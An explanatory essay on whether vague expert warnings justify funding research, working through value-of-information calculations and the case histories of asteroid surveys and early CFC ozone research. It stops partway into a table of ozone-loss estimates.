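# Whether imprecise expert forecasts should trigger research on a risk

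## The argument for funding research on a vague warning, and the objection to it

Experts sometimes warn of a grave danger without being able to say when it will come, how large it will be or how likely it is. Seismologists expect large earthquakes on known faults but cannot say when, and virologists expect another pandemic but cannot say which virus will cause it. Some AI researchers think future systems could cause a catastrophe, though they disagree widely about the odds. Governments and charities have to decide whether to fund research on such dangers. Some people argue that high stakes make a danger worth studying however vague the warning is. Others reply that funders should not base their decisions on a forecast nobody can test.

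A warning of this sort is an imprecise forecast, meaning a prediction that leaves open one or more of an event's date, size, probability and mechanism. An imprecise forecast can still be testable, provided some obtainable observation could show it to be wrong before anyone has to make the decision that rests on it. For example, "A magnitude 7 earthquake will strike this fault within thirty years" gives no exact date, but after thirty years everyone will know whether it was right. It is therefore testable for a planner who can wait that long, but not for one who must decide next spring.

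### What a forecast can leave open

A missing date is often the easiest gap in a forecast to handle, because an analyst can express the risk as a probability per year. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each year has about a 10% chance of occurring over a century. But the conversion needs a time window, and "sooner or later" doesn't give one. Without it, a research funder can't tell whether the findings would arrive in time, which is what matters most.

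How much a society should pay to avoid an event depends on the event's size, which a vague warning may leave open. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) covers global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could severely harm civilisation worldwide. It reports that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, partly because they define a catastrophe differently.

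Where the probability is open, experts may give numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, or they may agree on a number that rests on a faulty argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of an outcome has really calculated it on the condition that the argument is watertight. Let A stand for "the argument is sound". The full probability is then

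P(event) = P(event | A) × P(A) + P(event | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of an event at one in a billion, arguments of that kind fail one time in a thousand, and the event would have a 1% chance if this one failed. The possibility of a failed argument then adds one in 100,000 to the total probability. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, which therefore hardly affects the total. Ord and colleagues used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. They had reassuring numbers in mind, but the same correction applies to alarming ones, where it will often lower the total.

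Vagueness about the mechanism causes the most difficulty for research itself. If nobody knows how the harm would come about, researchers can't say what to measure, what protection would involve, or how much it would cost. A funder can still pay for work on the mechanism, but that work is less likely to settle anything.

### The argument for research

Studying a risk means spending money to learn how likely or severe a danger is, or what would reduce it. Reducing the risk is a separate expense, usually a much larger one. Barrett represents the two as successive choices in a decision tree, where a funder first decides whether to pay for research and then, with or without its results, whether to invest in protection. For example, physicists had asked whether collisions at RHIC, an American heavy-ion collider, might set off a global catastrophe. Protection would have meant cancelling the collider.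 According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, further theoretical research, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper bounds on that risk.

The argument for study has three premises:

1. If the danger is real, the loss would be very large compared with the cost of protection.
2. Research costs little compared with either.
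3. Someone will later decide whether to buy protection, and the findings could change that decision.

If all three premises hold, the research can be worth its cost even while the probability is in dispute, provided the probability is not negligible. The third premise matters more than its modest wording suggests. Barrett finds that research generally has the greatest expected value when it has a substantial chance of informing a choice between options. A funder who will buy the protection, or refuse it, regardless of the findings gains little from the research except knowledge.

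The philosopher Amanda Askell adds that thin evidence is itself a reason to do research. In *The Moral Value of Information* (2017), she compares a coin nobody has tested with one that someone has flipped a million times, with heads about half the time. A reasonable person gives heads a 50% chance on the next flip of either coin. Five heads in a row would shift the estimate for the untested coin a good deal and leave the other where it was. Askell describes the estimate for the untested coin as having low resilience, and argues that information is worth more where resilience is low.

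In Askell's medical example, a doctor prescribes a new drug that will extend life by either two years or ten, with even odds, while the established drugs give five years on average. If a conclusive trial showed that the new drug gives only two years, the doctor could switch back and gain three years for each later patient. Since the odds of that result are even, the expected gain is 1.5 years per patient. A trial of the established drugs would add almost nothing, since doctors already know how well they work. She names three conditions under which exploring is most valuable: the value of an option is very uncertain, certainty would bring large benefits, and the information takes few resources to get, with little harm from the delay. A pedestrian in the path of an oncoming car doesn't meet the last condition, because waiting to learn more could be fatal.

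### The objection

People who oppose such spending have several different complaints, and an answer to one need not answer the others.

One objection is that nobody can prove the forecast wrong. A warning that a catastrophe may come some day is compatible with every quiet year and every study that finds nothing. A research programme based on such a warning has no natural end, and this challenges the premise that findings could change a decision. Supporters can answer that researchers may be able to test a narrower question even if they can't test the warning itself. For example, nobody can refute "a large object will hit the Earth eventually", but astronomers can count the objects whose orbits come near it. This answer works only if researchers can name such a question and say beforehand which result would lead the funder to stop.

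Another objection is that the reliability of experts who forecast rare catastrophes is hard to check. Forecasters are usually judged by calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. A record builds up quickly for everyday events but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose an expert assigns a 1% chance to each of 300 separate dangers and none of them occurs. Even if 1% was right every time, there was about a 5% chance that none would occur, so 300 resolved forecasts would be only weak evidence that the expert exaggerates. Nobody has a record that long for catastrophes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument against using extinction estimates in public policy, though they do not object to such forecasting as academic work.

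The remaining objection is that the money might do more good elsewhere. A forum post, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, recommends dismissing low-confidence, long-range forecasts and focusing on harms that people can already observe. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes a more general argument. Its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) defends preferring strong evidence to high apparent expected value, and says that those who rely on explicit expected-value formulas often make "a fundamental mistake". GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that the less sure people are of their reasons for an action, the more they should hesitate to take it.

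Bayes' theorem gives one way to make this exact. Suppose grants in some field return on average twice their cost, with a standard deviation of 2. An analyst estimates that a speculative project will return 100 times its cost, with a standard error of 50. If the field's returns and the estimate's errors both follow a bell curve, the estimate gets a weight of 2²/(2² + 50²), or 0.16%, and the field's average gets the rest, so the project's expected return is about 2.2 times its cost. A less speculative project with an estimated return of 4 and a standard error of 1 gets a weight of 80% and an expected return of 3.6. The speculative project therefore has the lower expected return, even though its estimate was 25 times higher. This result depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, and an estimate of 100 deserves more weight in a field where a few projects do return hundreds of times their cost.

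Askell and GiveWell disagree less than they appear to. In *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, Askell (2019) argues that when two options have equal expected value, a funder should prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because funding it teaches the funder something useful for later decisions. She also grants that a sceptic may need substantial evidence before an option's expected value rises well above that of doing nothing. A sceptic can therefore accept her reasoning about equal options but deny that research on a vague warning ever has as much expected value as the better-evidenced alternatives. Whether it does depends on the estimates of expected value in each case.

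### A worked example

Suppose protection against a danger costs C = $10bn and prevents a loss of L = $1,000bn if the danger is real, which has probability p. A government that does nothing has an expected loss of p × L, while one that buys protection pays C for certain. The two are equal at the break-even probability, p = C/L = 1%. Protection is cheaper on average only when p is above 1%.

Without further information the government takes the cheaper course and faces an expected cost of min(pL, C), the smaller of the two amounts. Now suppose that a study could establish beyond doubt whether the danger is real. The government would then pay for protection only if it was, at an expected cost of p × C. The value of perfect information is the difference:

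value = min(pL, C) − pC.

Meteorologists use the same two quantities to judge whether weather forecasts are worth having. A forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives both. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) compares a warning system for icy roads with either always acting or never acting, whichever costs less.

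| Probability that the danger is real | Expected cost without a study | Expected cost with a conclusive study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10m (no protection) | $0.1m | $9.9m |
| 0.1% | $1bn (no protection) | $0.01bn | $0.99bn |
| 1% | $10bn (either course) | $0.1bn | $9.9bn |
| 50% | $10bn (protection) | $5bn | $5bn |

As the probability rises 500-fold, from 0.1% to 50%, the value of the study varies only tenfold, and a conclusive study that costs $100m pays for itself across that whole range. Expert disagreement over whether the probability is 0.1% or 50% therefore matters enormously for the $10bn decision but hardly at all for the $100m one. This is the best answer to the complaint that forecasters' skill can't be measured, because the funder doesn't need a skilled forecaster, only good reason to think the probability lies somewhere in a very wide band.

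The band has a floor, because below 1% the value of the study falls in proportion to the probability, and it drops under $100m when p is about one in 10,000. At 0.001%, the one-in-100,000 figure from the faulty-argument calculation above, the study is worth $9.9m, which is less than it costs. So a critic can defeat the proposal on these numbers only by arguing that the danger is extremely improbable, and calling the forecast vague does not establish that. The supporter has to give some reason for thinking that p is above the floor.

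Larger stakes do not justify every research proposal either. However large L is, the study is never worth more than C, because the most it can do is save the government from spending $10bn needlessly or show it that $10bn would be well spent. Someone who believes the loss would be near-infinite has a reason to buy the protection at once, but not to spend more on research than the protection costs.

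A study can be worth more than it costs and still be a worse use of money than the funder's next best project. If that project returns $10 of benefit for each dollar, the $100m study must be worth at least $1bn, and at p = 0.1% it falls just short. GiveWell's complaint also applies to the table itself, because the $1,000bn figure is a guess and the table assumes that a study could be conclusive.

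Barrett avoids guessing the dollar value of a catastrophe by comparing measures on how much they reduce risk per dollar. His illustrative model compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5bn, with stockpiling a year's food for everyone on Earth, at $1,800bn. The inputs are very imprecise. For example, he puts the annual probability of nuclear war anywhere from zero to one in a thousand. When the model includes nuclear war, the food stockpile reduces more risk per dollar in 80% of the simulated cases and asteroid tracking does in 20%, and perfect information is worth $2bn. When it leaves nuclear war out, tracking is better in 99.9% of cases and perfect information is worth $400m. Barrett's formula can assign value to research that leaves the choice unchanged, which the simpler formula above never does, so his dollar figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

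### When the study is weak

Few studies of a catastrophe could be conclusive, and Barrett treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what should be spent on research. A weaker study might detect a real danger 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger.

Take 10,000 warnings, each with a 1% chance of being true. Of the 100 real dangers the study detects 60 and misses 40. Of the 9,900 unreal ones it wrongly flags 990. After an alarm the probability is therefore 60 in 1,050, or 5.7%, which is above the break-even point, so the government buys protection. After an all-clear it is 40 in 8,950, or 0.45%, and the government does not. Its expected cost is

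10.5% × $10bn + 0.4% × $1,000bn = $1.05bn + $4bn = $5.05bn.

The study lowers the expected cost from $10bn to $5.05bn, so it is worth $4.95bn. That is exactly half the value of perfect information when the probability is 1%. CAWCR gives the general rule that, at the break-even probability, a study's value as a fraction of the value of perfect information equals its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate.

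It is right to act on the alarms in this example even though about 94% of them are false, but people may not tolerate that many false alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, note that the villagers in the fable apparently would not tolerate a false-alarm rate of around 67%, and take this as a sign that the villagers had not weighed the drawbacks against the benefits.

Away from the break-even point the weak study soon becomes worthless. At p = 0.1% an alarm raises the probability only to 0.6%, and the government still declines to pay. At p = 5% an all-clear lowers it only to 2.3%, and the government still buys. No result would change what it does. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the conditions that fix the limits. With H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and r for C/L, the study beats never acting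 if

H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − p)/p],

and it beats always acting if (1 − H)/(1 − F) is smaller than the same right-hand side. Here H/F is 6 and r/(1 − r) is 1/99, so the first condition requires p to exceed 1/595, or about 0.17%. The second requires p to stay below 1/45, or about 2.2%.

This removes much of the benefit that the conclusive study seemed to offer. The study is now useful only over a range of probabilities whose top is about thirteen times its bottom, and experts can easily disagree by more than that. A funder facing a range of probabilities that all look reasonable may be unable to tell whether the study has any value. For rare dangers, false alarms reduce a study's value more than missed dangers do, as Stephenson shows in general terms. In this example, raising the detection rate to 100% would lower the bottom of the useful range from 0.17% only to 0.10%, while cutting false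 alarms from 10% to 1% would lower it to 0.017%.

However, weak studies can be valuable in combination. At p = 0.1%, one alarm is not enough to justify protection, but a second alarm from a study with independent errors would raise the probability to about 3.5%. The two studies together would be worth about $257m to a government that bought protection only after both raised an alarm, while either study alone would be worth nothing. This requires the errors to be independent, which they would not be if both teams used the same doubtful model.

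### What the example assumes

In this arithmetic, a 1% chance of losing $1,000bn is no worse than a certain loss of $10bn. A government that fears the larger loss more will buy protection at a lower probability and accept more false alarms. Stephenson works through a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that occurs one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The expected loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but a user who wants to limit unusually large losses does best at 23%.

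It also assumes that protection works fully. If it worked only half the time, the break-even probability would double to 2%, and the conclusive study at p = 0.1% would be worth $0.49bn instead of $0.99bn. When the mechanism is unknown, nobody can estimate how effective protection would be, and its effectiveness could be close to zero.

The assumption about time matters most for undated dangers. If a real danger has an even chance of striking before the study reports, the value of even a conclusive study halves, to $4.95bn at p = 1%. When p is above about 2%, waiting for the result costs more on average than buying protection immediately. The lack of a date therefore seriously weakens the case for research only when the danger is likely.

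Finally, the example has only one danger and one funder. A research summary from the American Economic Association describes how removing one threat, such as catastrophic climate change, can lower what a society should pay to deflect asteroids, so an analyst who values each project separately may get the values wrong. The agency that pays for a study is also often not the one that would have to act on it, and Barrett lists the lack of a single well-funded body in charge of such risks as an obstacle to using his method.

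### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which people sometimes cite to defend research on vague warnings, is about protection rather than research. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which bars states facing a danger of serious or permanent environmental harm from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection. GDRC's commentary *The Rio Declaration* describes this as the first global codification of the precautionary approach. The declaration addresses scientific research separately, in Principle 9, which asks states to cooperate in improving scientific understanding and does not tie that duty to any threat.

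Under Principle 15, uncertainty is no excuse for delay, but the principle sets no probability at which a state must act. The argument for research is that reducing uncertainty is worth paying for, so a study has no value once the danger is certain or certainly absent. The two can therefore lead to different decisions. At p = 0.1%, $10bn of protection buys only $1bn of expected benefit, so a state could reject it as not cost-effective without violating Principle 15, yet the conclusive $100m study would still be worth its cost. At p = 50%, with a danger that may strike before the results are in, the state should buy the protection now, because putting it off for another study is the kind of delay Principle 15 was written to prevent.

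## Asteroid searches funded without a predicted date

Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth, but they can't predict when the next one will hit until they have found it and computed its orbit. Since the 1990s the United States has funded searches based on these estimates, which gave a probability of impact, uncertain by a factor of a few, but no date or place.

The process began when Congress asked NASA how to speed up the discovery of near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them near the Earth. In NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, the report of a workshop that met in 1991 and 1992, scientists granted that a large impact was extremely unlikely in any given year. They still thought it prudent to assess the threat because the consequences would be catastrophic, and they wanted any programme to start with a comprehensive search. At the discovery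 rate of the time, a nearly complete census of large Earth-crossing asteroids would have taken several centuries. The workshop proposed a network of telescopes that could finish it in about 25 years. *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe*, a 1992 summary, describes the network as six telescopes with apertures of two to three metres.

The workshop had good reason to put searching before protection. An asteroid on a dangerous orbit will typically pass moderately near Earth hundreds of times before it hits, so *The Spaceguard Survey* expected at least several decades between discovery and impact. A government could pay for the search first and decide about deflection only if the search found a dangerous asteroid. Congress had requested a separate study of ways to deflect or destroy an asteroid.

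In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across by 2008, according to its *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). The agency chose 1 km because a smaller object could devastate a region but would probably not cause a worldwide catastrophe. NASA set this deadline and measurable target without a predicted date for an impact.

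### How astronomers estimate the rate

No one has observed a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth, so astronomers estimate how often it happens from smaller and older impacts. Dust and sand-sized particles arrive every day. An object 50 to 100 metres across exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, and an iron mass about 60 metres wide formed Meteor Crater in Arizona some 50,000 years ago. The Moon has a much longer record of impacts, because erosion has erased all but the youngest craters on Earth. Small impacts are far more common than large ones, and astronomers can use how steeply the numbers fall with size to estimate the frequency of the rare large ones.

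The frequency of impacts can also be estimated from the number of objects that telescopes find still in orbit. The 2003 team estimated that there were about 1,100 near-Earth objects larger than 1 km and that one hits the Earth about every 500,000 years. It also estimated that half a million objects were large enough to get through the atmosphere, a threshold between 50 and 100 metres in diameter, and that one of these hits every thousand years. Both pairs of figures imply that each object has roughly a one-in-500-million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. They also imply that halving the diameter multiplies the number of objects by about four to six.

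These estimates involve some guesswork. A telescope records an asteroid's brightness, and astronomers have to assume how much light its surface reflects to work out its size. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that later measurements found near-Earth objects to be over 25% more reflective on average than astronomers had thought, which makes them at least 10% smaller. On the curve above, that correction alone would remove a fifth to a quarter of the objects over any given size. The crater evidence leaves more uncertainty. Barrett cites an estimate that a 1 km object hits about every 500,000 years, but its author adds that the cratering evidence can't exclude one every 100,000 years.

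Insurance Journal (2017) reports that in 2001 a British task force put the annual chance of an impact that would kill at least 1.5 billion people at one in 250,000, which is twice NASA's rate for objects over 1 km. That is a small disagreement for a forecast of catastrophe, and anyone deciding whether to pay for a search would reach the same decision with either number.

### What a catalogue changes

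An impact rate describes a population of unidentified objects. Once astronomers have measured an object's position on enough nights, they can calculate its orbit and predict when it will pass the Earth and how close it will come. These calculations show that nearly every object tracked this way will miss the Earth for at least the next century.

The 2003 team therefore held that only undiscovered objects contribute to the statistical risk. Finding an asteroid doesn't change its path, and the team noted that a catalogue does not eliminate the hazard of impact. But the surveys lower the probability that a reasonable person should assign to an impact. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) cites estimates that the chance of an object between 1 and 10 km wide hitting Earth within a century is about one in 120,000 given the surveys' evidence, compared with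 about one in 5,000 without it.

This 24-fold drop came almost entirely from finding asteroids whose computed orbits miss the Earth this century. Each one lowers the chance of a hit, and by 2021 astronomers had tracked over 95% of the objects larger than 1 km.

### NASA's 2003 study

By 2003 the surveys had found more than half of the large objects, and NASA asked a team of specialists whether to extend the search to smaller ones. The team did a cost-benefit analysis. It estimated the number of objects of each size and the damage they would do on land or at sea, then multiplied damage by collision rate to get an expected loss per year. It also simulated how well candidate telescopes on the ground and in space would find asteroids, given realistic weather and moonlight, and compared the cost of each system with the risk it would remove.

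The team expected the risk remaining in 2008 to average about 300 casualties a year worldwide. Tsunamis from ocean impacts made up 53% of this, global climatic disruption 30% and smaller land impacts 17%. The team recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects above 140 metres, which would reduce the average to under 30 casualties a year. Several systems could do this within 20 years for between $236m and $397m.

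If the catalogue prevented 270 expected casualties a year for a century, the most expensive of these systems would cost about $15,000 per casualty prevented. This figure understates the true cost for two reasons. The team used tsunami casualties partly as a proxy for property damage. And a catalogue prevents casualties only if someone later deflects the asteroid or evacuates the area it will hit, which costs extra and may fail. The team acknowledged that its estimate of avoidable damage could be an upper bound on the benefit.

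The team distinguished two services of a search, cataloguing and warning. Cataloguing finds an object years or decades before impact, early enough to deflect it. Warning detects it days to months before impact, when civil authorities can evacuate people but can't protect cities from damage. The team preferred cataloguing objects down to about 140 metres across, and expected the same telescopes to give warning of 60–90% of impacts by objects large enough to cause a serious air blast.

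### The 140-metre goal and NEO Surveyor

In December 2005 Congress asked NASA to survey objects 140 metres or larger, and George Mason University's *SNOOS* gives the target as a 90% complete catalogue by the end of 2020. NASA fell far short, with the catalogue about 38% complete in 2020 and 44% at the end of 2022, according to the website Live in the Future. Astronomers knew of 11,167 such asteroids in December 2024, out of an estimated 25,000 to 35,000, so even the completion percentage depends on an estimate of how many exist.

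NASA's main remedy is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat rather than by the sunlight they reflect. It can therefore find very dark objects, and it can search closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. Dreier (2023), writing for the Planetary Society, a space-advocacy group, expected it to make a near-complete catalogue possible within a decade of launch, whereas ground-based searches would need at least 30 years at their current rate. NASA committed to a development cost of $1.2bn and a launch by June 2028, according to Focus Technica's *NASA’s Planetary Defense Mission NEO Surveyor Successfully Passes Key Milestone*. This cost is three times that of the most expensive system on the 2003 team's list, though inflation explains part of the difference.

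NEO Surveyor's launch is now planned for September 2027, Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reported in May 2026. The spacecraft will travel to a gravitationally stable point about 1.5 million km from Earth, toward the Sun, and scan the sky for at least five years. It is still being assembled and tested. A contractor delivered its six-metre sunshade ahead of schedule in May 2026, and engineers were inspecting the sunshade in July, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*.

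### Whether the searches were worth their price

Newberry estimates what the surveys have bought so far. He takes their total cost as $600m and the chance of an impact by a 1–10 km object as one in 5,000 per century. He assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people, a quarter of the population, and that early detection would give a one-in-20 chance of averting those deaths. The cost per life saved is then

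$600m ÷ (1/5,000 × 1.9bn × 1/20) ≈ $31,600.

American government programmes commonly value a statistical life at around $9m, so the surveys were cheap by that standard. They are less attractive to a donor who wants the most good per dollar, because Newberry also says that the most effective traditional charities can save a life for about $3,500. But this comparison depends on how much the surveys cost. He mentions an earlier estimate of about $70m for the programme as of 2013, which may omit some costs. At that price, saving a life would have cost about $3,700, roughly the same as through the charities.

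Newberry admits that the one-in-20 figure is a placeholder, since nobody has ever averted an impact. If the true chance were one in 100, the cost per life saved would be $158,000, which a government would still accept.

Further searching for large asteroids is much less attractive. Newberry puts the cost at $1.2bn and calculates about $75,000 per life saved, but this second calculation omits the one-in-20 factor and assumes that the work could bring expected deaths close to zero. Including the factor raises the cost to about $1.5m per life. The price has doubled and the success of the earlier search has made the remaining risk 24 times lower, so each dollar buys about a forty-eighth as much as before.

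The remaining case for new telescopes rests mostly on smaller asteroids. In *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, published in *Management Science*, Palley, Jose and colleagues built a decision tree with more than 200 branches and calculated the probability of each. The options were the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, at an estimated $700m to build and operate, and NEO Surveyor, at another $800m. According to *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, an article from the Darden School of Business, where one of the authors teaches, asteroids of 140 metres or less pose a larger combined threat than those over 500 metres. The small ones are far more numerous, and astronomers have located almost none of them.

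The value placed on a human life affected the result more than anything else in the model. Rubin was worth its cost if a life was worth more than $1.18m, and adding NEO Surveyor was worthwhile above $3m. Published values run from $45,000 to $18.3m, and the American road-safety agency uses about $14.2m. NASA's $1.2bn commitment to NEO Surveyor is 50% more than the $800m in the model. If the threshold for NEO Surveyor rises in proportion, it becomes about $4.5m. That is still well below the American figure, but a government that uses one of the lower values would not find the telescope worth its cost. Disagreement about NEO Surveyor is therefore largely about the value of a life, and more precise impact rates would do little to settle it.

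### Barrett's measure, which puts no price on lives

Barrett compares measures by how much they reduce risk per dollar because he thinks the usual values of a statistical life may be unsuitable for catastrophes that could end civilisation. He uses the same comparison to value research.

Suppose the best option before any research costs c₁ and lowers the annual probability by d₁, while the best option after research costs c₂ and lowers it by d₂. Barrett looks for the research budget w at which the funder does equally well either way:

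d₁/c₁ = d₂/(c₂ + w), which gives w = c₁ × (d₂/d₁) − c₂.

For example, a $10bn measure might lower the annual probability by ten in a million. If research then found a $2bn measure that lowers it by eight in a million, the funder could have spent up to $6bn on that research and still achieved the same risk reduction per dollar. Barrett averages this maximum research spend over thousands of simulated cases, because nobody knows the true costs and probabilities in advance.

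His comparison of asteroid tracking with a food stockpile covers three dangers. For visible asteroids over 1 km, he assumes one impact every 300,000 years and multiplies that rate by the 15% of asteroids he takes to be undiscovered, which gives about one in 2 million a year. Dark comets that current telescopes may miss could add anywhere from nothing to four times the full asteroid rate. He puts the most likely annual chance of nuclear war at one in 10,000. Tracking and deflection help only against the visible asteroids, while the stockpile would help against all three dangers. He averages the results and converts them to a reduction in annual risk per $1bn spent.

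| Measure | With nuclear war in the model | Without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking and deflection | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 25 million |
| Food stockpile | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |

The ranking depends on a danger unrelated to asteroids. An agency responsible only for space would therefore choose tracking, while a government responsible for all risks might prefer food, even if both accepted every number in the model.

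Barrett counts tracking asteroids as protection, although a survey is research in the ordinary sense. His $400m estimate for the value of perfect information, which leaves out nuclear war, therefore covers learning more about the risks and the measures against them, and isn't an upper limit on what a survey should cost. His method also treats an event as either a global catastrophe or nothing, so it leaves out the benefit of saving a city, which is the main purpose of the newer telescopes. It ignores budget limits, a serious omission when one option costs $1,800bn. The derivation assumes that the average of a ratio equals the ratio of the averages, which is true only in special cases. Barrett offers the model as an illustration, and its dollar amounts should be treated as illustrative too.

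### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first ever formal warning to the United Nations' space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1% in February, and within days further observations had almost ruled out an impact on that date.

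Correctly calculated impact probabilities often rise and then suddenly fall like this. Early observations leave a long stretch of space through which the asteroid might pass. If the Earth takes up 1% of that stretch and every part is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1%. Better observations shorten the stretch, so the Earth takes up a larger share of it as long as it is still inside. If a later measurement puts the Earth outside the stretch, the probability drops to almost nothing. Of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1%, about 97 should miss.

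By June 2025, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same day was 4.3%. *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that researchers saw a possible danger to satellites and to any astronauts on the Moon. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but two of them, Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit, worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might see it sooner. The telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026.

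On the second date, 2024 YR4 was about 22 pixels from where it would have appeared on a course for the Moon, according to *Webb observations confirm safe lunar pass for asteroid 2024 YR4* (Oxford, 2026). It should pass the Moon at a distance of about 22,900 km. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), which has the latest results, gives a diameter of about 61 metres and reports that the February measurements rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

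A few hours on an existing telescope were thus enough to settle, two years early, a question that might have mattered to satellite operators. The asteroid was less than half the 140-metre minimum size in NASA's goal, but it was discovered eight years before the possible impact. The size estimate also helps predict the asteroid's orbit. Sunlight warms an asteroid unevenly, and the heat it gives off slowly pushes it off course by an amount that depends on its size, spin and surface. This drift is one reason why a computed orbit becomes less reliable over long periods.

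### How far the case supports research on other vague warnings

The surveys are strong evidence that the lack of a predicted date is no reason to refuse research. NASA paid for a search without knowing when an impact would come, nearly completed its first catalogue, and gave governments a much better estimate of the danger, at a cost per life they would accept for most other purposes. Both the 1 km goal and the later 140-metre goal defined completion in advance, which counts against the concern that the programme keeps inventing new work for itself.

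Asteroid impacts are easy to forecast in most other respects. The probability was known to within a factor of a few before the first survey began, and astronomers can use orbital mechanics to predict where a particular asteroid will be decades from now. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* (2013), a grant-maker's review of the field, called the risk "extremely quantifiable" and contrasted it with nuclear war, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the methods used for asteroids carry over to AI. Spaceguard is a weak precedent for acting on a warning with no agreed probability or mechanism, because the asteroid forecast had both.

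Comets show that the case for a search depends on what it can achieve. A large comet could do the same damage as an asteroid, its motion follows the same laws, and nobody can date the next impact. Yet the 2003 team advised against designing the next survey to look for long-period comets, which accounted for only about 1% of the total risk and were hard to catalogue. They spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly see them, and a new one may be found only months before impact. Now that surveys have removed most of the risk from large asteroids, Newberry thinks it plausible that comets pose about as much danger as the remaining asteroids, around one in 120,000 per century. He still expects a comet search to be significantly less cost-effective, unless someone finds a much better way to detect comets.

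## Ozone research and the falling estimates before the ozone hole

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone there absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. Like the asteroid forecast, the prediction had a known mechanism, but nobody could say how large the loss would be. Over the next ten years researchers revised their estimates several times, and by 1984 the expected loss looked small. Then British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

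### The 1974 prediction

CFCs are so inert that rain, seawater and the chemistry of the lower atmosphere remove very little of them. Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine atoms. Two reactions would then destroy ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to attack more ozone. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account of the controversy. According to the same account, the two chemists forecast an ozone loss of 7–13% over the next hundred years.

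The 1974 paper contained no figure for ozone loss. Molina and Rowland were unsure how fast air mixes upward, and they knew only roughly how much hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of water, the stratosphere contains. They also warned that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, because scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaves on the surfaces of particles.

The forecast could be tested in principle, but if it was right, waiting for the test would allow more damage. CFCs take years to rise into the stratosphere, so any damage would keep growing for some time after emissions fell. Given atmospheric lifetimes of 40 to 150 years, between 29% and 72% of the gas would still be in the air 50 years after its release.

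### The research that followed

An earlier concern about ozone had given chemists a head start. In 1971 some scientists suggested that exhaust from supersonic aircraft could deplete ozone, and *Towards a quantitative understanding of atmospheric ozone* dates the effort to build a database of reaction rates from that suggestion. Molina and Rowland could therefore compare chlorine with the nitrogen oxides in aircraft exhaust, whose effects others had estimated.

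In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require research on the ozone layer. According to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies had to study how human activity might change the ozone layer and how a change would affect public health, and to report every two years. The law also called for continuing measurements, which NOAA's *Program of research and monitoring for early detection of stratospheric ozone change* (1984) describes. A NASA workshop on CFCs covered laboratory chemistry, ozone trends, measurements of other gases and particles, and computer models. CFC manufacturers also paid for university research through a joint panel.

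Consumers boycotted aerosol sprays before the results came in, and CFC production had dropped sharply by 1976. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. Other uses continued, and governments had to decide whether to restrict those too.

### How the estimates moved

The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant.

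| Report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | Starting estimate |
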